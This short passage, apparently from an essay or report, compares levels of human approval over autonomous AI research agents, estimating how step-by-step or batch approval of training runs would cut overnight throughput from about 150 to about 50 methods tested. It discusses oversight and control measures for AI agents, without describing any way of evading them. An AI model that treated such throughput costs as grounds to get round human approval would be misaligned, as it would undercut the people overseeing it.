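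Both intermediate levels would eliminate most of the work agents do at night. In Anthropic's August study, a team of five agents could test about 150 methods in 48 hours. If a person had to approve each step and worked eight hours a day, the team could test about 50 in that time. A looser version of Level 3 could require approval only before each training run, and let a researcher approve a batch of ten runs before going home. The agents could not use the results of one run to design the next until morning, but the computers would keep running overnight. The drop from 150 to 50 might also matter less than it appears to, since the agents in that study typically needed only a couple of dozen attempts to overtake the best human idea.
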